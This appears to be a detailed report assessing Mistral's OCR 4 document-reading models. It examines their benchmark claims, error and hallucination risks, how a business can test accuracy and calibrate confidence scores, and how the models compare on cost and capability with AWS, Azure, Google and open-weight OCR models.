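A hospital that runs OCR 4 on its own server gets the same reading errors as a customer of the hosted service if both use the same version. Mistral hasn't published an error rate for any version. At the June launch, it published results from a human preference test and three benchmark scores, all for OCR 4.0, and recommended that customers evaluate the model on their own documents.

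### Mistral's preference test

Mistral obtained more than 600 documents in over 12 languages from outside vendors to represent real industrial uses. Independent annotators compared OCR 4's output with each rival's, document by document, without knowing which system had produced which. OCR 4 won 72% of these comparisons on average. The Next Web considered this result firmer evidence than the benchmark scores because people had judged real documents.

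Mistral's annotator comparison is decent evidence that OCR 4's output looked better than its rivals', but it doesn't measure error rates. If one model returned Delcourt's invoice as a tidy table with a total of €912, and another returned a messy table with the correct total of €972, an annotator could reasonably prefer the tidy one, even though the accounting program needs the correct total. OCR 4 could win every comparison and still misread one field on every page, if its rivals misread two. Mistral also chose the documents and the rivals.

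If the test consisted of 600 independent comparisons, chance alone would give the result a 95% margin of error of about 3.6 percentage points:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.72 \times 0.28}{600}} \approx 0.036$$

The true win rate on documents of this kind would then be between about 68% and 76%. Mistral hasn't said how many annotators judged each document, or whether every rival processed all 600. If a rival processed only 100, the margin of error for that comparison would be about ±9 points.

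An average can also hide a close contest. For example, win rates of 90%, 80%, 65% and 53% against four rivals average 72%, but a buyer comparing OCR 4 with the strongest rival would care only about the 53%. The average also depends on how ties are counted. If annotators called 25 of every 100 comparisons a draw and Mistral left those out, 72% would mean 54 wins and 21 losses. Mistral says only that annotators preferred OCR 4 to every other system on most documents, which fits both examples.

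### The three benchmark scores

OCR 4.0 scored 85.20 on OlmOCRBench, a benchmark from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit. The benchmark has 1,403 pages and 7,010 pass-or-fail tests. A test might check that a phrase appears in the output, that two phrases are in the right order, or that a number is under the right table heading. The overall score is the average of the scores in eight categories, including mathematical papers, old scans, tables and tiny print, so a small category counts as much as a large one.

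OmniDocBench measures how closely a model's output matches a reference transcript. Its sources range from academic papers and textbooks to handwritten notes and newspapers, according to the *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026). The overall score is the average of the results for text, tables and formulas, according to CodeSOTA, a site that tracks AI benchmarks. In CodeSOTA's own run, OCR 3 scored 90.1 for text, 70.9 for tables and 78.2 for formulas, or just under 80 overall. Mistral reports a score of 93.07 for OCR 4.0. A third of that score depends on how well the model reads formulas, which a company that processes invoices doesn't need.

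The third test, Crawl Multilingual, is Mistral's own. OCR 4.0 scored 0.98 and led in all eight language groups, with the widest gap in a group that includes Georgian, Armenian and Tamil. Mistral hasn't published the documents or the scoring method, so nobody else can check the result or tell what accounts for the missing 0.02.

When Mistral examined the supposed errors behind its public scores, it concluded that most were faults in the scoring. It described five kinds:

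- **Wrong reference answers.** The answer key contains typos, leaves out text or includes words that the page blacks out.
- **Equivalent formulas.** Two ways of coding a formula look identical on the page, but the benchmark treats them as different.
- **Split formulas.** A model returns one formula in several pieces, and the benchmark can't match them to the whole.
- **Columns.** A word that breaks across two columns, or a different assumption about column order, counts as a reading-order error.
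- **Headers.** The benchmark expects no headers, so Mistral removes them. The test then finds the same words in the page's title, where they belong, and counts an error.

A competitor's results support the complaint about formulas. LlamaIndex, an American company that sells document-reading software, examined the 440 mathematics tests that its own model had failed. *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues, 2026) found that 143 of the formulas would have looked right on the page. But such scoring faults affect every model to some degree. They do more to explain why a good model scores below 100 than why one model beats another, and they matter little for invoices.

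Mistral's other admission, that it produced all the competitors' scores itself, is more damaging to its ranking because small choices in the set-up can change a score considerably. Rangapur and colleagues raised their model's OlmOCRBench score by 2.4 points just by giving it a more detailed image of each page. In the same team's tests, six other models scored 1.8 to 5.7 points lower than in their developers' own tests. A lead of a few points over a rival could therefore disappear if the rival's developer chose the settings.

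### Does OCR 4 still rank first?

Mistral claimed the top OlmOCRBench score only among the models it had tested. In April, two months before the launch, IDP Leaderboard's *OlmOCR Bench*, a ranking run by the OCR company Nanonets, had already listed Nanonets' own model at 87.4. In October LightOn, a French competitor, published a score of 81.9 for OCR 4.1, lower than its predecessor's and behind the 87.6 for the open model Infinity-Parser2-Pro.

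Two well-known leaderboards are poor evidence against OCR 4 because their Mistral entries don't give a version and may describe older models. IntuitionLabs' *Mistral OCR 4.1 vs Cohere Parse* (2026) found a "Mistral OCR API" with a score of 72.0 on the Allen Institute's leaderboard and a "Mistral OCR" with 85.66 on OmniDocBench's.

Several small specialised models score higher than Mistral's 93.07 on OmniDocBench, where Mistral never claimed first place. The *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) reports 96.83 for its own model and 96.87 for TeleOCR. The *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) lists GLM-OCR at 95.22. These results are for version 1.6 of the benchmark, and Mistral doesn't name the version it used, so the gap is approximate. GLM-OCR drops to 85.08 on Wild-OmniDocBench, which uses photographed pages. A company whose drivers photograph delivery notes should expect a similar drop from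 any model and test those photographs separately.

Tables have produced the most contradictory results. Pulse, another competitor, maintains a benchmark of 1,820 tables in nine languages. *Evaluating Mistral OCR 4 on PulseBench-Tab* (Sid and Ritvik, 2026) reports a score of 86.2% for OCR 4.0, second only to Pulse's own product. On the same tables, Rangapur and colleagues measured 75% for OCR 4.1, which ranked eighth of nine models and reproduced only 14.8% of the tables perfectly. These results don't establish that the newer version is worse, because the two companies ran their tests separately and may have prepared the images and converted the output differently. IntuitionLabs also reports that OCR 4.1 fixed faults in OCR 4.0, including errors with tables in right-to-left scripts.

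In November LlamaIndex published *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed test of OCR 4.1 so far. It compares 19 configurations of commercial products on 4,317 pages from business and government documents, and penalizes errors according to the harm they could do. A single critical error, such as a wrong digit, limits an otherwise perfect page to 90 points out of 100, and a major error, such as a missing value, limits it to 95. Further errors lower the limit again, though by less on long pages.

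| Ability | OCR 4.1 | Best of the 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 85.1 | 91.1 |
| Formatting | 82.0 | 93.6 |
| Tables | 81.8 | 94.6 |
| Charts | 1.2 | 92.6 |
| Locating content on the page | 81.8 | 88.6 |
| Forms | 75.2 | 81.8 |

OCR 4.1 came 17th overall with 67.8. Its chart score is close to zero because by default it treats charts as pictures and doesn't extract their data. With charts excluded, since they rarely appear on invoices, it would average 81.2 and rank 13th. It made about two critical errors per page, although many of these pages hold far more numbers than Delcourt's invoice.

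With Mistral's annotations switched on, OCR 4.1 rose to 13th place in the full ranking, but its critical errors increased to about seven per page. Its scores for text, tables and forms hardly changed, so most of the extra errors probably came from charts that it now tried to read. A company that wants figures from charts should check them especially carefully.

Rangapur and colleagues report that OCR 4.1 passed 54.1% of the tests in a benchmark of 721 French pages chosen for their difficulty, while the best model passed 72.1%. OCR 4.1 passed 39.4% of the tests on forms. On handwriting it passed 11.5%, compared with 41.2% for the best model. Because the pages were hard, these results are a poor guide to accuracy on clean printed invoices. But a French insurer probably shouldn't automate handwritten accident reports without a successful test of its own.

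Users report more mixed results with handwriting, though these reports are only anecdotal. In spelk's forum thread, one user wrote that Mistral read a batch of handwritten email addresses correctly on the first attempt, after ChatGPT had needed many corrections. In meetpateltech's launch-day thread, another user found that OCR 4.0 read ordinary Malayalam handwriting accurately but mistook a slightly different style for Kannada, another Indian language.

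| Test | Version | Mistral's score | Highest score in the comparison | Source of Mistral's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OlmOCRBench | 4.0 | 85.2 | 85.2 (OCR 4.0) | Mistral |
| OlmOCRBench | 4.1 | 81.9 | 87.6 (Infinity-Parser2-Pro) | LightOn |
| PulseBench-Tab | 4.0 | 86.2 | 93.5 (Pulse Ultra 2) | Sid and Ritvik |
| PulseBench-Tab | 4.1 | 75 | 84 (OCRia-1) | Rangapur and colleagues |
| Difficult French pages | 4.1 | 54.1 | 72.1 (OCRia-1) | Rangapur and colleagues |
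| ParseBench-2 | 4.1 | 67.8 | 90.1 (LlamaParse) | Doulcet and colleagues |

The claim to first place doesn't hold for the version now on sale. It is unclear how far behind OCR 4.1 is, because every score in the table comes from Mistral or a competitor, and the publisher's own product usually wins. OCR 4.1 did tie for first, with 0.90, on the text portion of an earlier benchmark from LlamaIndex, a competitor. It seems to read ordinary text about as well as the best models but to be weaker on complicated tables, forms and handwriting.

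### Text that isn't on the page

The most dangerous OCR errors are those that look correct. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella et al., 2026), a study of OCR on historical Uruguayan documents, distinguishes invented text from ordinary misreading. A model invents text when it writes a plausible word that has no visible basis on the page or contradicts it, whereas reading a faded "e" as a "c" is a misreading.

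The character error rate (CER), the usual measure of OCR quality, rises only slightly when a model invents text. On a page of 3,000 characters, an invented sentence of 60 characters adds two percentage points, about the same as 60 scattered typing errors. A reader would notice the typing errors but could miss the invented sentence, which might be a payment condition that the supplier never wrote.

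Doulcet and colleagues found that, on one page of text, OCR 4.1 with annotations produced a table of percentages that didn't exist. LlamaIndex's older scoring method, which checks whether the real content is present, still gave the output 98.6 out of 100, the same as a correct transcript. The new method gave it 58.7.

Models can also invent text when a document uses an unfamiliar script. *GlotOCR Bench* (2026) tested OCR models on a wide range of scripts. On average, their output was in the correct script 12.5% of the time, in a different script 68.4% of the time and blank 6% of the time. The blank rate ranged from 42.1% for dots.ocr to zero for Hunyuan-OCR, so the average is a poor guide to OCR 4.1. French and German invoices don't raise this problem, but a trading company with documents in Georgian or Khmer should have someone who reads the language check a sample.

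Mistral hasn't said how often OCR 4.1 invents text. One user reported that OCR 4.0 had invented sentences, which a second AI model caught. Another user in spelk's thread sends documents to two or three suppliers and compares the results. Both checks are sensible, but two models can make the same mistake and each extra reading costs money.

PDFs created directly on a computer are easier to check. They already contain their text, so software can search the file for every amount and name in the transcript. Any that don't appear in the file are worth reviewing. Scans can't be checked this way, which makes them the more important part of a test.

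### Choosing and labelling the documents

A useful test starts with a random sample of documents from the past few months, drawn separately for each type. Staff who pick documents from memory tend to choose the best or worst examples. Rare types need to be overrepresented, because two handwritten invoices in a sample of a hundred would reveal almost nothing about accuracy on that type. To estimate overall accuracy, the company then has to weight each type's results by its share of the documents it actually processes.

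In this invented example, a company tests 500 one-page invoices and counts how many come back with every field right:

| Type | Share of all invoices | Tested | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDFs created by computer | 70% | 150 | 147 (98%) |
| Clean scans | 20% | 150 | 138 (92%) |
| Faint or stamped scans | 8% | 100 | 75 (75%) |
| Handwritten invoices | 2% | 100 | 40 (40%) |

OCR 4.1 got 400 of the 500 invoices fully right, or 80%. Weighted by the company's real mix of invoices, its accuracy is 93.8%. The breakdown by invoice type is more useful than either total, because the company could automate the computer-made PDFs and send every handwritten invoice to a clerk.

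Two people should type in the correct values from the page without seeing the model's output, and a third should settle any disagreements. Mistral's audit of the public benchmarks found mistakes even in carefully prepared answers. If each person takes two minutes per invoice, the first two need about 33 hours in total to label 500 invoices, which cost $2.50 to run through Document AI.

Doulcet and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 5.5, a small language model from Anthropic, for grading outputs. It usually preferred a correct output to a faulty one, but when both contained errors, it chose the one with the more serious error 29% of the time. Real outputs often contain errors, so people should set the correct answers, and ordinary software can then compare the fields.

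The company also needs to decide in advance what counts as an error. Their severity rules adapt easily to invoices:

| Severity | Examples |
|---|---|
| Critical | A wrong digit in an amount or account number; a correct value in the wrong field; a value in a field that is blank on the page |
| Major | A missing value; an amount without its cents |
| Minor | A typing error in the supplier's name |
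| No error | 1250.00 instead of 1,250.00; the same date in another format |

These rules count marking a value as illegible as only a major error, but a wrong guess as a critical one. That suits a back office, because a clerk can fill in a missing value but may never notice a wrong one.

A buyer's test should count text the model invents separately from other errors. *RxScribe Bench* (2026), a test on Indian prescriptions, divides inventions into medicines, clinical values and administrative details, and reports the number of each per run. A single combined rate could make a model that invents drugs look the same as one that invents clinic addresses. A test on invoices could likewise count invented invoice lines and bank details separately from harmless additions. The sample should include forms with blank fields and invoices without an order number, because they give the model an opportunity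 to make something up.

The company should run the test with its normal scanner and settings and the exact identifier `mistral-ocr-4-1`. It should save the OCR text as well as the final fields, so it can tell whether OCR 4.1 misread the page or Mistral Small 4 picked the wrong value. A second run costs another $2.50 and shows whether each invoice gives the same result again.

### Why 99% accuracy isn't enough

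Suppose OCR 4.1 and Document AI get each field right 99% of the time, and every invoice has 12 fields. If errors strike independently, the chance that all 12 are right is:

$$0.99^{12} \approx 0.886$$

If a company extracts 12 fields from each invoice with 99% accuracy per field, and errors are independent, about 89% of invoices would be fully correct. To get 99% of invoices fully right, the company would need about 99.92% accuracy on each field. A supplier that advertises "99% accuracy" should therefore say whether it means characters, fields or whole documents.

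In practice errors cluster, since a bad scan can spoil several fields at once. Suppose the 500 test invoices contain 6,000 fields and 260 errors, a field accuracy of 95.7%. If the errors were independent, only 59% of the invoices would be fully correct. If all 260 fall on the same 100 invoices, 80% are fully correct. The company can't tell from field accuracy alone how many invoices a clerk will have to repair, so it should also measure the share of invoices that are fully correct.

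### Checking the confidence scores

A review threshold works only if errors tend to get low scores. Mistral hasn't published any evidence on how well OCR 4's scores predict errors. If the scores are well calibrated, about 95% of words scored 0.95 are correct. If only 80% are, the model is overconfident, and a threshold that looks strict will let many errors through.

To check, the company requests word scores and matches each labelled field to its words in the OCR text. Totals and invoice numbers are usually single words. For longer fields, the lowest word score is the safest choice. It then sorts the fields into bands by score and counts how many in each band are right. The 6,000 fields in the example might give this result:

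| Score | Fields | Correct | Accuracy | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.98 | 4,800 | 4,790 | 99.8% | 10 |
| 0.90 to 0.98 | 800 | 720 | 90% | 80 |
| 0.50 to 0.90 | 300 | 195 | 65% | 105 |
| Below 0.50 | 100 | 35 | 35% | 65 |

If the scores in the second row average 0.95, the model is overconfident there, since only 90% of the fields are right. The scores are still useful because accuracy falls steadily as the scores fall. The company therefore doesn't need to reject the model for imperfect calibration, as long as it sets its threshold by the measured accuracy rather than by taking the scores at face value.

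With a threshold of 0.90, clerks would check 400 fields and find 170 of the 260 errors. With a threshold of 0.98, they would check 1,200 fields and miss only ten errors. That is ten more fields to check for each additional error found. If a clerk needs ten seconds for a highlighted field, each additional error would cost about 83 cents to find at the labour cost used earlier, far less than the $30 it can cost to correct a wrong payment. The higher threshold is clearly better for amounts and account numbers. The lower one would be enough for a field that never affects a payment, such as the supplier's fax number.

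A smaller share of fields would go to the clerks in the company's normal mail, because the sample contains so many difficult invoices, so the company should weight these counts by document type too. It should choose the threshold using half of the invoices and confirm it on the other half, since a threshold may fit one set perfectly partly by luck. If the software will use block scores in daily use, the test has to use them too.

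A threshold can't catch a field that the model left out, and an invented value may score high enough to pass. The company should therefore list the missing and invented fields that the threshold missed, and count how many the arithmetic check or a comparison with the purchase order would have caught.

If 300 randomly chosen invoices contain no invented bank details, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 invoices without a single case. Because these errors are so costly, comparing every account number with the supplier's record is cheaper than trying to prove that the model never invents one.

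## Comparing it with American cloud services and open models

A company that has labelled 500 invoices to test OCR 4.1 can run the same files through a rival. Azure would charge about $5 and Google up to $50, a small expense compared with the 33 hours of labelling. The Next Web attributed Mistral's edge to its combination of structured output, low cost and a version that customers can run themselves. Mistral has competitors on each of these, but a single supplier rarely competes on all three.

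### Prices for the same task

The American services are AWS Textract, Azure Document Intelligence and Google's Document AI, which is unrelated to Mistral's product of the same name. They charge different prices for reading text, rebuilding tables, matching form labels to their values, and extracting fields. Mistral charges one price for text, tables and labelled blocks, and another dollar per 1,000 pages for extracting fields.

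The AWS prices below are the Oregon rates in *Amazon Textract pricing*, and Google's come from *Document AI pricing*. The Azure prices are less certain because they are approximate figures that a Microsoft forum moderator gave in reply to a customer's question (Naveen Kumar, K Krishna, 2025, *What is the cost of document intellegence service with form recognizer*). Prices may be higher in European regions.

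| Task, per 1,000 pages | Mistral | AWS | Google | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | $4 ($2 in batch mode) | $1.50 | $1.50 | About $1.50 |
| Tables and layout | $4 ($2 in batch mode) | $15 | $10 | About $10 |
| Form labels and values | $5 | $50 | $30 | About $10 |
| Standard invoice fields | $5 | $10, English only | $100 for one-page invoices | About $10 |
| Fields the customer defines | $5 | $25, or $40 with Insights | $30 | About $30 |

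For plain text, Mistral costs 2.7 times as much as any of the three, or a third more in batch mode. The gap widens with volume, because AWS's price drops to $0.60 per 1,000 pages after the first million in a month and Google's drops to the same level after five million. Reading ten million pages in one month would cost $6,900 at AWS, about $10,500 at Google and $20,000 with OCR 4.1 in batch mode. A company that only wants to search old letters by keyword has no financial reason to choose OCR 4.1.

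The order reverses for tables, where AWS charges almost four times Mistral's standard price, and Google and Azure charge two and a half times. For customer-defined fields, the American prices are five to eight times Mistral's. Parthasarathy (2024), in *Unlock Unprecedented Value with Azure AI Document Intelligence Custom Extraction*, announced a cut in Microsoft's price for these fields from $50 to $30.

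Mistral's price advantage is smaller for standard invoices, where Azure charges only about twice as much. Google's invoice parser costs ten cents per document of up to ten pages, so Delcourt's single page would cost as much as a ten-page telephone bill. Google's custom extractor costs less than a third as much for one-page invoices, plus $438 a year for hosting.

Language support also limits the choice. According to AWS's *Amazon Textract FAQs*, Textract's invoice feature, handwriting recognition and question-answering feature, Queries, work only in English. To process Delcourt's French invoice, the furniture maker would have to buy forms and tables together, at $65 per 1,000 pages, and then write code to match labels such as "Total TTC" to its own fields. Textract reads printed text in more than 40 languages, but the list does not include Greek, Irish or Maltese, all official EU languages.

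AWS's higher price partly pays for work that Mistral leaves to the customer. AWS returns a position and a confidence score with each extracted value, so an accounting program can immediately highlight a doubtful total. With Mistral's Document AI, the customer's software first has to find the value in the OCR blocks. At 2,000 invoices a month, the difference between $5 and $10 per 1,000 is $10 a month, which is less than a programmer would charge to build that search.

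Textract Insights, a new AWS feature, splits a file that contains several documents, classifies each one and fills in up to 30 customer-defined fields for $40 per 1,000 pages. It supports six languages, including French and German. But AWS offers it only in two American regions, so a European company that wants its invoices to stay in Europe can't use it.

### A million pages of mixed paperwork

Suppose a French company processes a million pages a month. Of these, 700,000 need only plain text, 100,000 contain tables, and 200,000 are one-page invoices in French. The table uses standard prices. For the invoices, it uses the prices of AWS's forms-and-tables combination and Google's custom extractor.

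| Pages | Mistral | AWS | Google | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700,000 of plain text | $2,800 | $1,050 | $1,050 | $1,050 |
| 100,000 with tables | $400 | $1,500 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 200,000 invoices | $1,000 | $13,000 | $6,000 | $2,000 |
| **Total** | **$4,200** | **$15,550** | **$8,050** | **$4,050** |

Azure is $150 cheaper than Mistral, which rules out any general claim that Mistral is the cheap option for back offices. The result depends on the mix. If the company had only plain text and standard invoices, and *s* were the share of invoices, Mistral and Azure would cost the same when:

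$$4(1-s)+5s = 1.5(1-s)+10s \quad\Rightarrow\quad s=\tfrac{1}{3}$$

Mistral is cheaper when the share is above a third. Using batch mode for the plain text lowers that threshold to 9%. Needing fields outside Azure's invoice model, such as a building site or an internal project code, also lowers it, because Azure then charges $30 instead of $10. With custom fields on all 200,000 invoices, Azure's total rises to $8,050, nearly twice Mistral's.

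EU processing would probably raise Mistral's total to $4,620, which is $570 more than Azure's. If each page a clerk checks costs 50 cents, the company recovers that difference if better accuracy means clerks check 1,140 fewer pages a month, or about one page in 900. For a workload like this, the choice between Mistral and Azure should depend on the accuracy test.

The company could also send its plain text to AWS or Azure and everything else to Mistral, for $2,450 a month. That saves $1,750 a month but requires two contracts, two accuracy tests and a way to sort pages before any model reads them. It makes sense for an archive, which somebody can route separately. For the daily post, the saving probably doesn't justify the extra work.

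### Offline OCR from Microsoft and Google

Like Mistral, Microsoft lets customers run commercial OCR themselves, packaging several Document Intelligence models as containers. Connected containers process documents on the customer's machines and send usage figures to Microsoft for billing. Disconnected containers work offline once the customer has downloaded a licence file.

Microsoft publishes much of the self-hosting information that Mistral leaves to its sales team. Its *Containers in disconnected (offline) environments* gives the download commands and hardware requirements for each model. The invoice container needs eight processor cores and 16 GB of memory (24 GB recommended) and runs without a GPU, so a hospital may already own a suitable server. The container stops working when its licence file expires, so the hospital has to plan the renewal.

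The price also looks manageable. Microsoft's *Accelerate information extraction from documents* lists an offline plan of 1.2 million pages a year for prebuilt models, which include invoices and layout. Those pages would cost $12,000 at the ordinary rate of about $10 per 1,000, and Microsoft discounts such plans. The hospital with 200,000 pages a month would need two plans, at a total of at most about $2,000 a month. The estimate for self-hosting OCR 4 assumed $5,000 a month for Mistral's licence, plus the cost of a GPU server.

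Getting the containers is harder. According to *General questions*, Microsoft offers disconnected containers only to organisations with an enterprise agreement that it regards as strategic customers or partners. They must also explain why they need to work offline, for example because regulation forbids sending any data to the cloud. The containers have no service-level agreement or compliance certifications. A medium-sized furniture maker would probably have to use the connected version.

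The technology is also older. According to Microsoft's *Install and run containers*, the newest container version, from November 2024, covers only text and layout. The invoice model dates from July 2023 and the custom models from August 2022. They may still read clean printed invoices well, but a buyer should test the container rather than the hosted service, which can give different results.

Google's offline product, Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped, is much larger. It is a set of racks that provides a private copy of many Google services and is designed never to connect to Google. Google lists OCR among these services, with 46 supported languages, 24 experimental ones and a dedicated GPU machine. A ministry that already has the racks could add OCR easily, but hardly any organization would install them only to process invoices.

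Google Cloud's *Learn about character recognition features* describes OCR output that includes text and the positions of words and paragraphs, but no invoice fields. It lists a limit of five pages and 20 MB per file, so Delcourt's invoice, with its 30 pages of sales terms, would have to be split into seven files. As with Mistral's container, the customer needs a second model to fill in the invoice fields.

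### Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud

AWS lists Textract only in its own data centres. Four of the regions where it is available are in the EU: Ireland, Frankfurt, Paris and Spain. By default, AWS may use the documents Textract processes to improve its AI services and may store some of them in another region. A customer who picked Frankfurt for data residency therefore also has to set an opt-out policy.

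For buyers who want more separation, Amazon opened the AWS European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg in January 2026. Amazon's *AWS launches AWS European Sovereign Cloud and announces expansion across Europe* (2026) describes it as physically and logically separate from the company's other regions. Only EU residents operate it. As Wittig (2026) points out in *AWS European Sovereign Cloud (EUSC)*, the local companies are still subsidiaries of the American parent, so American law may still apply to them.

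It also lacks Textract. A draft list that AWS (2025) published shortly before the launch didn't include the service, and at the end of November 2026 Textract's list of regions still didn't include Brandenburg. In March, Wittig, whose company sells software there, found that other services were missing too and that the support team was so small that the same two people answered every request. Some of those gaps have since closed.

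The sovereign cloud offers SageMaker, the service through which Amazon sells OCR 4 elsewhere. It's worth asking Amazon early whether OCR 4 is available in Brandenburg, because the local marketplace couldn't bill customers by usage in March, according to Wittig's report.

A company can also rent a GPU there and run an open model. Amazon's *Sovereignty without compromise* says machines with NVIDIA's L4 chip are now available. *AWS Sovereign Cloud*, from heise online, reports that Mantle, a planned system for running AI models, should prevent Amazon's staff from seeing what customers send or receive. That would suit law firms and tax advisers if the models on offer include one that reads documents well.

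In France, Google and Microsoft instead supply technology to clouds that French companies run. Thales controls S3NS, which uses Google's technology, and Orange and Capgemini own Bleu, which uses Microsoft's. Having French companies run the clouds addresses more of the objection about ownership than Amazon's arrangement does. But a buyer should first check that the catalogue includes the specific OCR service, since Textract's absence from Brandenburg shows that a sovereign cloud can go a long time without one.

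### Open models that anyone can run

Open-weight models are a more serious challenge to Mistral's self-hosting offer than anything from the American clouds. Baidu, the Chinese search company, released Unlimited-OCR the day before Mistral launched OCR 4. Unlimited-OCR's MIT licence allows free commercial use, with no sales call or page metering. Many other open-weight models are available, and most are small enough to run on a single GPU.

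| Model | Developer | Parameters | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited-OCR | Baidu | 3 billion | MIT |
| PaddleOCR-VL | Baidu | 0.9 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-OCR | DeepSeek | 3 billion | MIT |
| GLM-OCR | Zhipu AI | 0.9 billion | MIT |
| olmOCR 2 | Allen Institute for AI | 7 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| Docling | IBM and others | A toolkit that combines several models | MIT |

Licences can change between versions, so the company's lawyers should read the licence file that comes with the exact version it downloads. At two bytes per parameter, the largest of these models takes up about 14 GB and the smallest less than 2 GB, so the weights of any one of them fit in the 24 GB of memory on an L4 GPU. Mistral Small 4 needs about 119 GB.

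Unlike the rest, Docling is a toolkit for converting files. When a PDF was made on a computer, Docling can copy the text already stored in it, which avoids misread digits. In the earlier test example, 70% of the company's invoices were PDFs of this kind, so it could extract their text for free and pay for OCR only on the scans.

The best open models score about as well as OCR 4 on public benchmarks. Baidu's October 2026 model scored 94.02 on OmniDocBench, according to *Unlimited OCR Works 2* (2026), and its June predecessor scored 93.92. Mistral reported 93.07 for OCR 4.0. Each developer ran its own test, so the gap is too small to matter. Baidu also reports the highest scores for text and tables that continue across a page break, in documents of up to several hundred pages. Handling these well would help with long price lists and account statements.

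The Allen Institute reports a score of 82.4 for olmOCR 2 on its own OlmOCRBench, and LightOn reports 81.9 for OCR 4.1. olmOCR 2's lead is less surprising given that the Institute trained it on checks very similar to those in the benchmark.

Scans and photographs are a harder test, and here the open models differ enormously. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) tested them on clean pages, digitally degraded ones and real-world images. The overall score averages text, formulas and tables. Because formulas pull it down and rarely appear on invoices, the table scores are more useful to a back office:

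| Model | Tables, clean | Tables, degraded | Tables, real-world | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logics-Parsing-v2 | 91.6 | 90.4 | 82.6 | 69.1 |
| dots.ocr | 88.2 | 84.1 | 66.7 | 64.0 |
| Unlimited-OCR | 87.5 | 80.5 | 60.2 | 59.6 |
| DeepSeek-OCR-2 | 75.6 | 66.6 | 57.2 | 52.5 |
| DeepSeek-OCR | 46.0 | 45.5 | 30.1 | 42.1 |

Baidu's Unlimited-OCR scores more than 27 points lower on real pages than on clean ones, while Logics-Parsing-v2, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, scores nine points lower. Baidu's model is still slightly ahead on OmniDocBench, with 93.92 against 93.33, so a company choosing between the two from that leaderboard would pick the one that handles documents such as crumpled delivery notes far worse.

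The ranking can also change with the language of the documents. *MonkeyOCRv2* (2026) presents a 0.7-billion-parameter model that scored 83.3 on the multilingual benchmark MDPBench, ahead of PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 at 75.0. It trailed both PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 and GLM-OCR on general document parsing. One training run took six to seven days on 64 GPUs, which would cost about $12,000 at Thunder Compute's rental price for a similar chip, not counting data, staff and failed attempts. At that cost, new open models will probably keep appearing every few months.

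An open model is also cheap to run at high volume. DeepSeek reports that DeepSeek-OCR can process more than 200,000 pages a day on one A100 GPU. At Thunder Compute's price of about $1.09 an hour, that is 13 cents per 1,000 pages. Ten million archive pages would take 50 days and cost about $1,300, compared with $20,000 for OCR 4.1 in batch mode.

DeepSeek-OCR has the worst table scores in the comparison above, so few companies should use it for the archive. But a better model could run at a quarter of the speed and still finish the job for about $5,200, and an engineer could spend a month on the project before the total approached Mistral's price. A one-off archive is one of the best reasons to self-host an open model, though not to self-host OCR 4.

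The case is weaker for a small volume of daily post. Without the assumed licence, the hospital with 200,000 pages would pay about $36 per 1,000 instead of $61, most of it for the engineer. A hosted service would still be far cheaper for any page that is allowed to leave the building.

### What Mistral's licence adds

At the assumed $60,000 a year, Mistral's licence costs as much as half an engineer. The licence is worth paying for if it saves the company that much work, or if Mistral's model reads the company's documents noticeably better than the free models do.

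Some of the saving is plausible. OCR 4 returns text, labelled blocks and confidence scores in one documented format. Several open models, including MonkeyOCRv2, also locate and label blocks, but usable confidence scores are harder to get from them. A company can set its serving software to report the probability of each piece of text, but it then has to combine those probabilities into a score for each word or block and check how well the score predicts errors.

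The company can also use Mistral's hosted service for development and as a backup. With an open model, it would need to find a host or build a second installation. Choosing Mistral also gives the company a vendor to call for help when a new version breaks the invoice import.

Mistral's contract adds less protection than a buyer might expect, because Mistral limits its liability and the right to use the model ends with the licence. Nobody can realistically withdraw an MIT or Apache licence for a copy the buyer has already downloaded, so the buyer can keep using the same open model for ten years if the results are good enough.

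Customers who use an open model have to handle security themselves. Some models come with their own code, which the company's security staff should read before it runs on a server that holds personnel files. Most of the models in the licence table are Chinese, and some buyers' purchasing rules exclude Chinese software. A model on a machine without an internet connection can't send documents to its developer, but a public authority may still find the rule hard to change. In that case, olmOCR 2 and Docling are the obvious options to try first.

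Field extraction hardly affects the choice, because the customer probably has to run a second model either way.

### Using Gemini or another general-purpose model

Gemini, GPT and Claude can read a page image and return the fields in one step. They charge by the token, so the bill depends on how much text they produce. Suppose a model costs $0.50 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, and a page image counts as 1,000 input tokens. Transcribing 1,000 pages of 1,000 tokens each would cost $3.50. Returning only the invoice fields, at 200 tokens a page, would cost $1.10, compared with $5 for Mistral's Document AI. Models that reason before they answer produce extra tokens, which can multiply the bill.

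Reading the page directly can also help a general model recover a hidden digit. With Delcourt's invoice, Mistral Small 4 received the wrong total as text, without the image of the stamp. A general model reading the page would have the stamp, the net amount and the VAT together, and might work out that the hidden digit is a 7. But if the supplier has added up its own invoice wrongly, the model may silently correct the total, and the furniture maker would book an amount that isn't on the invoice.

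Specialised models have competed well with general ones on quality. The 0.7-billion-parameter MonkeyOCRv2 beat GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL-235B, a model more than 300 times its size, at document parsing. OpenAI has released stronger models since, so a current general model is still worth testing. For routine invoices, the larger drawback is that general models don't provide a dependable position and score for each value. They are better suited to rereading the few pages that fail the arithmetic check, where a higher price per page hardly matters.

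### The Rogo and Anaqua claims

Mistral's launch post quotes two customers who compared OCR 4 with other products. One of them, Rogo, which makes AI software for financial research, reported equivalent accuracy at roughly one-eighth of the cost and one-seventeenth of the delay. In the post, Rogo compared OCR 4 with unnamed "leading agentic document parsers", but The Next Web wrote that the comparison was with Rogo's old provider.

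The difference matters because an agentic parser is slow and expensive by design. A language model works on each page in several steps, such as enlarging a chart, reading off the values and checking the result. If Rogo paid Mistral's standard price of $4 per 1,000 pages, the other parsers cost about $32. That is believable for an agentic parser, but customers replacing a $1.50 text service or Azure's $10 invoice model won't save seven-eighths of their bill.

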